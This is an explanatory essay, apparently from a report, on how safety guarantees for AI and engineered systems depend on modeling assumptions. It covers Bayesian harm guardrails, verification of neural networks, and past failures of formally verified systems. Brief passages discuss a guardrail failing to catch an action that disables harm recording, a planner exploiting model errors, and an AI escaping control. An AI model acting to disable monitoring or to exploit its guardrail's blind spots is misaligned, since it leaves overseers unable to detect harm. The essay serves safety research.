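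The testing time depends on how quickly engineers can run the trials. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Few control systems receive input so rarely. A flight controller has to respond many times a second, and somebody also has to check that each response is right.

Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to extrapolate how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. Meeting the aircraft requirement would mean finding a last bug that appears so rarely that the search would take at least 45,000 years.

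Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected running time until the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones are hard to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

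Redundancy does not get around these numbers, because it relies on an assumption of independence that also needs testing. In the earlier example of two obstacle detectors, about 3,000 successful trials of each can support a miss rate below one in 1,000. If the detectors fail independently, the pair's miss rate is then below one in a million. Testing the pair's rate directly takes about 3 million trials, and engineers who skip those trials are relying on independence without having tested it. Butler and Finelli make this objection to systems that run several separately written programs and compare the results. They argue that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates that regulators want.

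These limits strengthen the case for proofs about software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers cannot rely on continuity in software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and not from too much of some measurable stress. A beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine, but a program that handles the inputs 9 and 11 correctly may fail on 10. A proof can cover every input, and engineers can then use their tests to check physical assumptions, where each measurement is also evidence about nearby cases.

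Even for physical quantities, though, data alone cannot show that the chance of exceeding a limit is below one in a billion. If the hardest-braking car among 2,995 reaches 9 m/s² and the engineers set the limit at 10 to be safe, probably fewer than one car in 1,000 brakes harder than the limit. To say how many fewer, the engineers need an assumption about how quickly harder braking becomes rare, and they can't check it against the sample because no car in it exceeds 9.

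### Whether future cases resemble the trials

All these calculations assume that future cases come from the same source as the trials. Suppose a car completes 3,000 trials on dry roads without failure. If a tenth of its real trips are on wet roads and it fails on one in 20 of those, its overall failure rate is at least one in 200. The 3,000 trials support a rate below one in 1,000 only on dry roads. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

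Engineers often choose difficult tests on purpose. Lützow and colleagues point out that the statistical guarantee then applies to the cases test designers would produce, not to the cases the system will meet in use. Attackers are a more serious problem because, as Dickson said of DNA synthesizers, they search for the inputs that cause failure, so the failure rate in random trials may be a poor guide to how often they succeed.

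Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a practical example with a car's brakes on a test bench. They recorded eight hard stops from 100 km/h. The disk and pad were the same each time, but they started out cold, hot, wet or rusty, and were sprayed with water during one stop. A single model fitted to six of the stops also covered the other two.

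That is encouraging, but eight stops support only a weak guarantee. By the formula above, an engineer who fits six limits to six stops can guarantee an average coverage of only one in seven. According to the brake study, a useful guarantee would take considerably more tests, over a wider range of conditions and with varying brake commands. Every stop in the study used the same brake pressure, so the statistics would not cover a driver who brakes differently.

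The study also addresses design changes, such as installing a new brake pad. Until engineers have enough measurements of the new pad, they have no statistical guarantee, so Lützow and colleagues recommend widening the model by a margin "derived from engineering judgment or prior experience". Once new measurements arrive, the engineers choose a number between 0 and 1 for how far they still trust the old data. Zero discards the old data, and 1 keeps all of the earlier uncertainty. Engineers therefore rely on expert judgment again when the system is least familiar, although new data can later replace some of it.

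### A probability for each theory

A system could consider many models and give each a probability, instead of testing only one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to limit the risk of an AI system's actions. They call each model of the world a theory. A theory's probability depends on its prior weight (how plausible it was before the data came in) and on how well it predicts the data. Before each action, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

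They explain the idea with a committee of wise people, each of whom has a different theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the others may outweigh the member who is right. If it uses the highest estimate, the true risk cannot be greater than that. But some theories are much less plausible than others, and a committee that always used the highest estimate might never allow anything.

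Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, and selects the theory with the highest product. They prove that after enough independent observations, the true probability of harm is no greater than the probability under the selected theory. The proof does not give the number of observations needed. It requires that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero, and that no two theories on the list make identical predictions about the observations.

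A guardrail can allow a dangerous action if the true theory is missing from those it considers. For example, if three equally weighted theories put the risk of an action at 0.1%, 1% and 3%, the average is about 1.4% and the guardrail's cautious estimate is 3%. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would allow this one. But if the true theory is a fourth one that fits the data equally well and puts the risk at 20%, the action is almost seven times as dangerous as the supposed upper limit of 3%.

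More data of the same type won't reveal the mistake, because all four theories predict the same observations and differ only about what this action will do. Bengio and colleagues explain that when the true theory is missing, the weight moves toward the listed theories that come closest to predicting the observations. Those theories may still be badly wrong about an action that nobody has tried.

Adding the fourth theory to the list may not help. Suppose it gets a weight of 1% and the others get 33% each. The product is 0.0099 for the 3% theory and 0.002 for the 20% theory, so the guardrail still selects 3%. The proof does not apply here because the data never distinguish between the theories.

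Bengio and colleagues have a second rule that handles this case. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight, keeps each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, and uses the highest risk among those it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept. With a prior weight of 1% and δ set to 5%, α has to be below 0.0005. The fourth theory's share of the weight is well above that, so the guardrail keeps it and the estimate rises to 20%.

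To choose α, someone has to judge how small the true theory's prior weight might be. A very small α is safer but keeps many wrong theories that make harmless actions look dangerous. Bengio and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a simulated ten-armed slot machine that "explodes" if a reward is too high. Ten hidden binary digits determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 possible theories. All had equal prior weight, and the true one was always among them.

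The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. The proof guarantees a correct upper limit with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values, the estimates were still usually high enough, but mainly because of the safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimates were usually too low.

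Theories that fit the data equally well can arise in practice. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that correctly predicts harm with one that predicts whether anyone will record it. The data cannot distinguish the two as long as the recording works. But they make different predictions about an action that would disable the recording, which is the case where the guardrail's accuracy matters most.

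### Sets of distributions

A complete true theory of the world is a demanding requirement, and Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy has developed with Alexander Appel since 2020, weakens the requirement. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges a course of action by its worst expected result across the set. This is one way to handle the Knightian uncertainty described earlier.

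A hypothesis of this kind can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might state that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and give no probabilities for the other digits. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the digits, so it will be wrong if something too complicated to model is producing the others. The partial hypothesis is true whatever those other digits are. The following-distance rule similarly leaves open what the driver ahead will do.

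In the example of the four theories, an engineer could replace the 3% theory with a set in which known causes contribute 3% and unknown causes add anything from 0 to 20 percentage points. The worst case is then 23%, so the guardrail would block the action. This bound covers the true risk of 20% even though nobody has thought of the fourth theory.

This set still excludes a risk of 30%. The true distribution has to lie in at least one set that the agent considers, but the engineer chose the 20 points without data about the unknown causes. If the engineer lets unknown causes add any amount, the worst case is 100% for every action, so the bound is vacuous. An agent that uses sets of distributions therefore doesn't need an exactly right theory, but it still needs a limit on what the theory leaves out.

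### A guarantee that depends on a guessed number

Research on safe Bayesian optimization shows how an assumption about a limit can cause problems in an ordinary engineering method. Bayesian optimization tunes a machine by trying a few settings and using statistics to predict how others will perform. The safe version, which began with the SafeOpt algorithm in 2015, tries only settings that very probably satisfy a safety constraint. An engineer might use it to tune a robot arm without letting it swing too far.

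SafeOpt needs to know how sharply results can change from one setting to another to decide which untested settings are safe. It relies on the user's upper bound on the norm of the function relating settings to results. The norm is a number that is larger for functions that vary more. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that SafeOpt is overcautious if the bound is too high and may try dangerous settings if it is too low.

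In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) found this assumption to be a serious problem in practice. They knew of no practically relevant case in which anyone had used realistic knowledge of a machine to derive a number for the bound. Some numerical methods estimate the norm, but they give only lower limits on it. Data can therefore show that a guess is too low but not that it is high enough, just as an experiment can refute a model but not validate it.

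The problem affects more than the proofs. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that invalid bounds led to "significant safety violations" in numerical experiments. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice, as long as their safety depends on such a bound.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which requires two numbers that engineers are more likely to know. These are the largest possible measurement error and the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the result can change as the setting changes. Suppose a machine's safety margin must stay above zero, and an engineer measures a margin of 5 at one setting. If the measurement is wrong by at most 0.5, the true margin there is at least 4.5. If the margin also changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting, every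 setting less than 2.25 units away is safe.

Using a Lipschitz constant instead of the norm, as LoSBO does, is a clear improvement, because engineers can often say something about how quickly a machine responds, but few could about the norm. But if the margin can actually change by 4 per unit, a setting 2 units away might have a margin of −3.5. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that both of LoSBO's numbers are also unknown, and that the Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm.

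That paper and *PACSBO* instead estimate the norm from data as the algorithm runs, and the 2025 paper also proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Some assumption about the function is still necessary, because it might have a narrow spike between two tested settings that no finite number of measurements elsewhere would reveal. An engineer needs a reason to think the machine does not behave like that.

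### Learned models with measured errors

Researchers have also begun to measure the errors of world models learned from data. In a simple case from the brake study, Lützow and colleagues had no equations for what happens inside the hydraulic unit, so they trained a neural network to predict its pressure. They then added enough uncertainty to the network's predictions to cover the measurements. This method doesn't require anyone to understand the network, but its statistical guarantee still depends on future braking resembling the tests.

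An AI agent that plans its own actions makes this condition much harder to meet. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a planner can favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a learned model is accurate on average but rates one plan in 1,000 as excellent when it is dangerous. A planner that compares 1,000 independent plans has about a 63% chance of finding at least one such plan, and may choose it because of its high rating. An error rate measured on randomly chosen plans would greatly understate the danger.

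The survey also notes that a model can leave out information that matters for safety and still contain everything needed to predict success at a task. A robot's model might predict delivery times perfectly without recording whether a person is standing behind a shelf. Checking those predictions against actual delivery times would not reveal the omission.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) reviews methods that measure how far a learned model's behavior differs from the real environment's. Current estimates often assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution, or that the agent has already explored every situation. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the robot has never met one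 there.

Delgrange proposes that agents should update their error estimates as they gather data and rely on the model only where those estimates are good enough. Until then, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified. A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps a set of models that all fit the data and accepts a new policy only if it performs at least as well as the old one in every model. According to Delgrange, that method does not yet scale to general environments, and the wider proposal is a research agenda that nobody has carried out.

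If it worked, the robot would avoid the shortcut because it had too little data there, even if nobody had thought of forklifts. That would be an advantage over an engineer's handwritten model that left them out. But the robot's records have to show that the shortcut is unfamiliar. If forklifts started using the main corridor, where the robot has plenty of data, the robot's error estimate would stay low until it encountered one.

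## Whether wider bounds reduce the judgment needed

An engineer who doubts an assumption can often weaken it instead of gathering more data, for example by allowing for other cars to brake harder. This makes it easier to believe that the model is adequate, but makes the bound less informative. Proponents and critics of guaranteed-safe AI disagree about how far modelers can weaken their assumptions. If modelers could do so until hardly anyone doubted the model, and still prove something useful, cautious assumptions would replace most expert judgment.

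### A bound that needs very little

In some medical studies, cautious assumptions alone give useful bounds. Suppose 1,000 patients take a new drug. Doctors follow up 800 of them and find that 80 came to harm. The other 200 moved away or stopped answering letters, so nobody knows whether they came to harm.

If q is the share of the lost patients who came to harm, the harm rate among all 1,000 is 0.08 + 0.2q. Nobody knows q, but it must be between 0 and 1, so the harm rate is at least 8% (if all the lost patients are well) and at most 28% (if all of them came to harm). The bound is 20 percentage points wide, which is the share of patients the doctors lost track of.

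Economists call this approach partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes the bound as agnostic because it requires no assumption about why the data are missing. Researchers more often assume that data are missing at random, which here means that the lost patients were harmed at the same rate as the others. Under that assumption, q is 0.1 and the harm rate is 10%. But some patients may have stopped answering because the drug made them ill, or because they felt well and saw no reason to reply. Manski considers the missing-at-random assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment.

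A larger study would not by itself narrow the agnostic bound. If doctors enroll 10,000 patients and again lose a fifth of them, the bound is still 20 points wide. Tracing 150 of the original 200 lost patients would reduce it to 5 points, whatever those patients' outcomes. Manski (2025) argues more generally in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that better data can ease the problem without entirely removing it.

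This bound requires so few assumptions because the outcome has only two values. Suppose the doctors instead want to know the average hospital bill, and the 800 patients they followed up had bills averaging $1,000. One lost patient with an enormous bill could raise the average to any level, so the agnostic approach gives no upper limit. If the doctors assume that no bill exceeds $1 million, the average is at most $200,800, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed maximum. The agnostic approach still works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient's bill exceeded $10,000.

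Logic alone often sets no useful limit on the quantities in a world model, such as how hard a car can brake or how many people a pathogen can infect. These quantities are more like hospital bills than like harm that is either present or absent. Someone has to supply the limit from knowledge of cars or pathogens.

Even the range from 8% to 28% depends on assumptions. Manski (2003) writes in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that inference always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process. The doctors' records also have to be right. If 5% of the 720 patients recorded as well had an unnoticed problem, the true rate could be as high as 31.6%. The range also describes only these 1,000 patients. Applying it to future patients requires judging that they will resemble those in the study and allowing for chance differences between the two groups.

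### Deciding when to stop

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" states that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". Between assuming nothing about the lost patients and assuming that they match the others, there are many intermediate choices. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) uses one that limits how far the risk can differ between the two groups, for example by a factor of three. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a similar assumption for election polls, which limits how far the people who don't respond can differ from those who do. For the 1,000 patients, assumptions of this kind give the following bounds:

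| Assumed risk for the lost patients | Harm rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 8% to 28% |
| Between a third of the others' risk and three times that risk | 8.7% to 14% |
| Between half the others' risk and twice that risk | 9% to 12% |
| The same as the others' risk | 10% |

Each row is more informative than the one above it but harder to believe. The law doesn't determine which row to use, and Manski writes that it doesn't prescribe how to assess credibility. The 2024 paper suggests choosing the factor from expert opinion or data, or trying several factors and showing how the conclusion changes.

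How much judgment this takes depends on the decision. If a regulator rejects any drug that harms more than 30% of patients, the first row is enough to clear this one without any judgment about the lost patients. If the limit is 15%, the first row doesn't settle the matter. The regulator then has to judge whether more than 70 of the 200 lost patients came to harm, which would be more than three and a half times the rate among the others. That is easier than estimating the true number, because an expert might be confident that it isn't above 70 without having any idea what it is.

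Wider bounds reduce the judgment needed by less as the limit gets stricter. With a regulatory limit of 10.5%, the drug fails if more than 25 of the lost patients came to harm. If they came to harm at the same rate as the other patients, the number would be 20. To rule out more than 25, the expert needs to know nearly as much as someone forecasting the number.

When a cautious bound is too wide to use, people are tempted to strengthen the assumptions. Manski gives the example of William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, statisticians who in 1954 suggested allowing for the worst case among people who did not answer a survey. Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. But the size of the errors was no evidence that the people who did not answer resembled those who did.

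Manski would rather accept a wide bound and look for a decision that works reasonably well across it. Suppose an existing drug harms 15% of patients and a new drug harms somewhere between 8% and 28%. If everyone gets the new drug and its true harm rate is 28%, the rate is 13 points higher than it needed to be. If everyone gets the old drug and the new one's true rate is 8%, it is 7 points higher. Giving the new drug to 35% of patients limits the excess to about 4.6 points in either case. This rule, called minimax regret, minimizes the largest possible excess and requires no guess about q.

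It does require a choice of values, since a more cautious regulator might look only at the worst outcome and give everyone the old drug. It also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect other patients, so it would not suit a decision about a contagious disease.

### Worst-case driving

An overly cautious bound makes a self-driving car leave a gap that is too long for traffic. Koopman and colleagues examined the many physical conditions that affect that gap, beyond the faulty brakes and unusual accidents described earlier. With some materials, friction between the tires and the road lets a car brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²). A proof can therefore treat 1 g as the limit only if owners are restricted in which tires they may fit. On a downhill slope, a car presses less firmly on the road while gravity pulls it forward. In a bend, the tires use some of their grip to turn the car,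 which leaves less for braking.

These conditions can change over a very short distance. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared tire track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. The average friction over a kilometer of road would not show this difference.

If a modeler assumed the worst about everything, cars would have to keep the 727 m gap that Koopman and colleagues calculate for ice, which takes 29 seconds to cover at 25 m/s. At that speed, a lane of 5 m cars keeping that gap carries about 120 cars an hour, compared with about 2,000 at the 40.5 m gap calculated for two cars with good brakes on a good road. Koopman and colleagues doubt that other road users would tolerate, on a warm summer day, gaps meant for an icy hill.

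They also reject two easier alternatives. Putting probability distributions into the following-distance formula would give up much of the benefit of a proof, and choosing a "worst" value that real cars sometimes exceed would only hide the problem.

Their remedy is to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, which they call micro-operational design domains. One region might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another might be any icy hill. Engineers prove a safe gap for each region using only that region's limits, and they can test the region's worst case on a track. The car changes regions as it drives, for example before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather. If it is outside all the normal regions, it switches to a defensive mode, which usually means stopping. Developers can begin with broad regions in which the car is slow and cautious,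 and add less restrictive ones later.

The proof for each region assumes that the car has correctly selected that region. Suppose a car selects the region for good brakes on a good road and keeps a gap of 40.5 m, but undetected ice reduces its braking to between 0.1 and 0.3 g. Koopman and colleagues calculate a gap of 338 m for that condition. Unlike the narrower model, the single worst-case model would have covered the ice.

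Even a very reliable selector leaves some risk. If a car changes region 20 times on a trip, and each choice has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being too optimistic, about one trip in 500 includes a stretch where the proof does not apply. Most of those stretches would end without a crash, because the front car seldom brakes as hard as it can.

Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only "shuffling uncertainty around", an objection similar to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about world models in general. They answer that the uncertainty is now in a form that suits real driving. A car can use maps, weather reports and past experience to estimate which conditions are likely, and can choose a more cautious region when it is unsure.

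Using separate regions is better than keeping a 727 m gap everywhere, but it replaces one judgment with several. Someone has to decide how likely ice is after rain on a cold night, and how much evidence the car needs before it leaves the cautious region. The regions are useful only if the car can detect which one it is in, so it may have to test its brakes from time to time. Koopman and colleagues leave the full mathematics of changing regions to future work.

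No range, however wide, makes up for a variable that the model lacks, such as the fallen cargo.

### "A flop rather than a foom"

Hatfield-Dodds thinks the whole approach fails here. In the discussion under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being vacuous, and asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers.

Dalrymple had already answered a similar doubt in another online discussion, where a reader did not believe a verifier could handle the enormous number of states in a realistic world model. Dalrymple replied that a verifier can find sound bounds in finite time, even for a model with infinitely many states. The bounds might be too loose to justify confidence in what the AI proposes to do, but then nobody would let the AI do it. Dalrymple called this "a flop rather than a foom", meaning a disappointment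 instead of an AI that rapidly escapes control. Dalrymple did not expect existing verification methods to scale well, and thought the hard part was finding a good framework for building world models.

Both can be right, because Hatfield-Dodds is talking about whether the bounds would be useful and Dalrymple about whether they would be dangerous. But Dalrymple's reply depends on two conditions. The first is that the world model is adequate, because otherwise a dangerous action can be approved even when the bound is loose.

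The other condition is that people respond to a failed proof by holding the system back. They could narrow the model instead. For example, lowering the assumed braking limit from 8 to 7 m/s² shortens the safe gap without changing how any real car brakes. A company that is losing money because its cars leave long gaps has a reason to believe the lower figure. Manski describes a similar temptation among researchers, who have incentives to hold assumptions "far stronger than they can persuasively defend". A company might also deploy the system without a proof, especially if its competitors have none either.

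### Bounds on neural networks

Another version of the objection concerns bounds on the AI system itself. Here the extra width often comes from the method of calculation rather than from caution about the world. In an example from Omohundro, x lies between 0 and 1. The value of x − x is always 0, but basic interval arithmetic treats the two x's as if they could differ, so it puts the result between −1 and 1. The extra width gains nothing, because x − x can never take the added values.

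A neural network combines numbers this way in layer after layer. If each layer unnecessarily doubled the width of the bounds, 20 layers would make them about a million times wider. A commenter in the same discussion predicted that interval bounds on Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, would be vacuous, and said that such bounds become far too wide even for tiny networks doing toy tasks.

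Recent results support this criticism of intervals, but other methods do much better. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested bounds on attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each token (a word or part of a word). One test measured how evenly a network with only 1,218 parameters spreads its attention, on a scale from 0 to about 1.8. The interval bounds were about 1.46 wide, so they ruled out very little. A more sophisticated method produced bounds between 0.02 and 0.14 wide.

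Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They measured how often they could prove that part of the network would keep giving most weight to the same token when its input changed slightly. In the second layer, their method succeeded in 48% of cases and intervals in 27%. CROWN, a widely used method that tracks linear relationships between inputs and outputs, succeeded in only 0.2%. A search for counterexamples found none in 78% of cases, so no method could have proved more than about 78%. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the new method proved 41% of cases, when at most 91% could have been proved, and took about 45 minutes per sample.

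These bounds are far from vacuous, but they cover very small changes. The largest change Zhang and colleagues allowed in these tests was about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the bounds do not cover a prompt that differs by even one word. Beyond the first layer, the method also relies on an error that they estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but the bound is guaranteed only if the factor they chose is large enough.

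Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies a single attention head, one of the many units in a language model that compare tokens. When every number in the input can vary within its own interval, finding the head's exact worst case is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Ataei's approximate method gave tighter bounds than CROWN on every head of GPT-2, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The method's error grows with the square of the size of the allowed input change, so doubling the change can roughly quadruple the error.

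Ataei also points out that without a guarantee on how loose a bound is, nobody can tell a weak proof from a fragile model. This makes Dalrymple's "flop" harder to interpret. If a proof fails, the developers may not know whether the system is dangerous or the method is too crude, and they can easily persuade themselves that the method is at fault.

Network size is a further obstacle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how seven tools tackled 25 sets of problems. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the networks in a set of problems about vision transformers, which are image classifiers that use attention, had only about 70,000 parameters. Llama 3 405B has almost six million times as many. The team that proposed the vision transformer problems made the networks shallow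 and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and let each pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range.

For larger language models, researchers have added assumptions or made weaker claims. *BlockCert* (2025) gives an overall error bound for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The bound requires a limit on how much each part of the network can magnify an error. That limit could not be proved for all inputs, so the paper treats it as a modeling assumption, combines it with errors measured on test prompts, and does not claim a formal guarantee for every input. This is another example of Manski's law, since the stronger assumption makes the result more useful but less certain.

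Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write that existing formal methods are not readily applicable to large language models, so they calculate limits on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt. Their method searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. If it finds two, with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.05%, the total chance of harm is at least 0.15%. This lower limit is sound, given the judgments of the classifier or person that decides which answers are harmful. It can show that a model is unsafe but not that harm is rare, which requires an upper limit. Their upper limit comes from random samples and holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

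So far, sound bounds on language models either cover only tiny changes to the input or establish little about safety. This counts against any plan to verify such a model directly, but Ammann and Omohundro do not propose that. In Omohundro's plan, the AI can work in any way, but it has to produce a program or control policy along with a proof that the program or policy meets the safety requirements. A checker then examines the proof and doesn't need to bound the network. The commenter who predicted vacuous bounds replied that requiring this for every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

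Omohundro's plan still needs a model of what the program or policy will affect. Omohundro expects AI to supply better theorem provers, which can narrow the bounds where crude calculation made them too wide, but not where the modeler widened them because nobody knows what will happen.

The following-distance rule shows that a bound on the physical world can be both useful and believable, so Hatfield-Dodds's claim is too sweeping if it covers every domain. The claim is much more convincing for systems that talk to people. Another commenter under Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model in which people might do anything after reading a chatbot's answer would certainly be adequate, but no verifier could use it to prove that the answer is harmless, because that proof requires someone to decide which reactions to leave out.

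## What has happened when assumptions behind verified systems failed

People have used and attacked formally verified systems long enough to learn how their guarantees fail. Most of the evidence concerns software, because testers can run a program millions of times and developers can usually trace a failure to particular lines of code.

A proof about a program depends on assumptions about other software as well as the physical world. It assumes that the compiler translates the program correctly, that the operating system and the network behave as the model allows, and that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Computer scientists call everything the proof assumes is correct, including the specification, the trusted computing base.

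### A verified compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested C compilers with Csmith, their tool for generating random programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably wrong. In three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning.

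One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation stages preserve a program's meaning. Six of the bugs that made it produce wrong code were in the front end, which reads the source program and which the proof did not cover. One of them made a comparison give 0 instead of 1.

Two more bugs came from a wrong assumption about the range of a parameter. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory on a PowerPC processor, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, so it can reserve at most 32,768 bytes. The developers left this limit out of their model of the processor because they expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject numbers that were too large. It did, so no faulty program was produced.

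CompCert's main developer responded to the reports partly by extending the proof to some of the front end. In early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues could find no wrong-code errors with Csmith, after about six years of processor time. They found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert. These stages rearrange a program to make it faster. Because all the compilers were given the same kind of test, this is good evidence that the proof prevented bugs, though not for features that Csmith never used, such as strings and floating-point numbers.

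### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers so that it can survive if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol for agreeing on the order of requests, and these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes whose developers had proved that the systems implement their protocols correctly.

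"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, found over more than eight months of reading code and running tests. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and nine of those could make a server crash or hang. Two more were in specifications and three in verification tools.

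The shim bugs include failures of all three kinds of assumption:

- **Dynamics.** Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old data.
- **Parameter ranges.** Verdi's developers assumed that any message would fit into one packet. If a server that had fallen about 2,500 requests behind tried to catch up, the message was too large, and a healthy server stopped answering its clients.
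- **State space.** Verdi's proof had no variable for memory. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of memory while working out what to send it. The function that failed came directly from verified code.

The specification bugs weakened the guarantee, though they did not make any server misbehave. Users of a system like IronFleet generally expect each request to take effect exactly once. The program did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of what they had promised. They added a comment to the code saying so.

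The worst of the tool bugs was in a script that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, the script did not detect the error message and reported success, so any program would have passed. The prover did crash on some computers, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. Reordering two checks in the script fixed the bug.

The developers of the three systems confirmed all the problems. They quickly fixed the tools and some of the shim bugs, but the memory bug looked hard to fix because that would require reasoning about how much memory the verified code uses. Fonseca and colleagues also built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified parts, and these tests can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

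### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, researchers at Stanford University published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still read some of the traffic the key was supposed to protect.

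When a device receives one of the four messages twice, it installs the same key again and resets a counter meant to make the encryption of every message different. Once the counter repeats, the encryption becomes much weaker.

This did not contradict the theorem, because the 2005 proof modeled how the two sides agree on a key but had no variable for how often a device installs it. The state-space assumption had failed, as it would if cargo fell between the two cars in the earlier example.

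Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, but in 2018 they found new versions of the attack that got around them, and proposed better countermeasures. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) explains that nobody had yet given a formal argument that the repairs worked. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and its parts interact in subtle ways. The paper presents the first model detailed enough to detect the 2017 attacks. The attacks appear in the model until the countermeasures are added, after which a theorem prover establishes that the keys stay secret. The model also drops the assumption that encryption is perfect even when a counter repeats.

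So the repair included a larger model and a new proof, but only after people had found the missing variable by other means.

### seL4 and attacks on its surroundings

Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the seL4 kernel, publishes the assumptions behind its proofs. The proof of functional correctness assumes that about 600 lines of low-level assembly code are correct. It also assumes that the hardware works according to its specification, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users of some processors no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool verifies its output.

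One of the proofs is about confidentiality and shows that one program cannot learn another's secrets through the kernel, as long as the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers write that they know this assumption is false. The proof covers the places where the kernel stores data, but not timing channels, through which a program gets information by measuring how long an operation takes.

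In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that used such channels on most modern processors. To save time, a processor carries out some instructions before it has determined whether they are needed. If they are not, it discards the results but leaves traces in its cache (a small, fast memory), which another program can detect by timing its own memory accesses.

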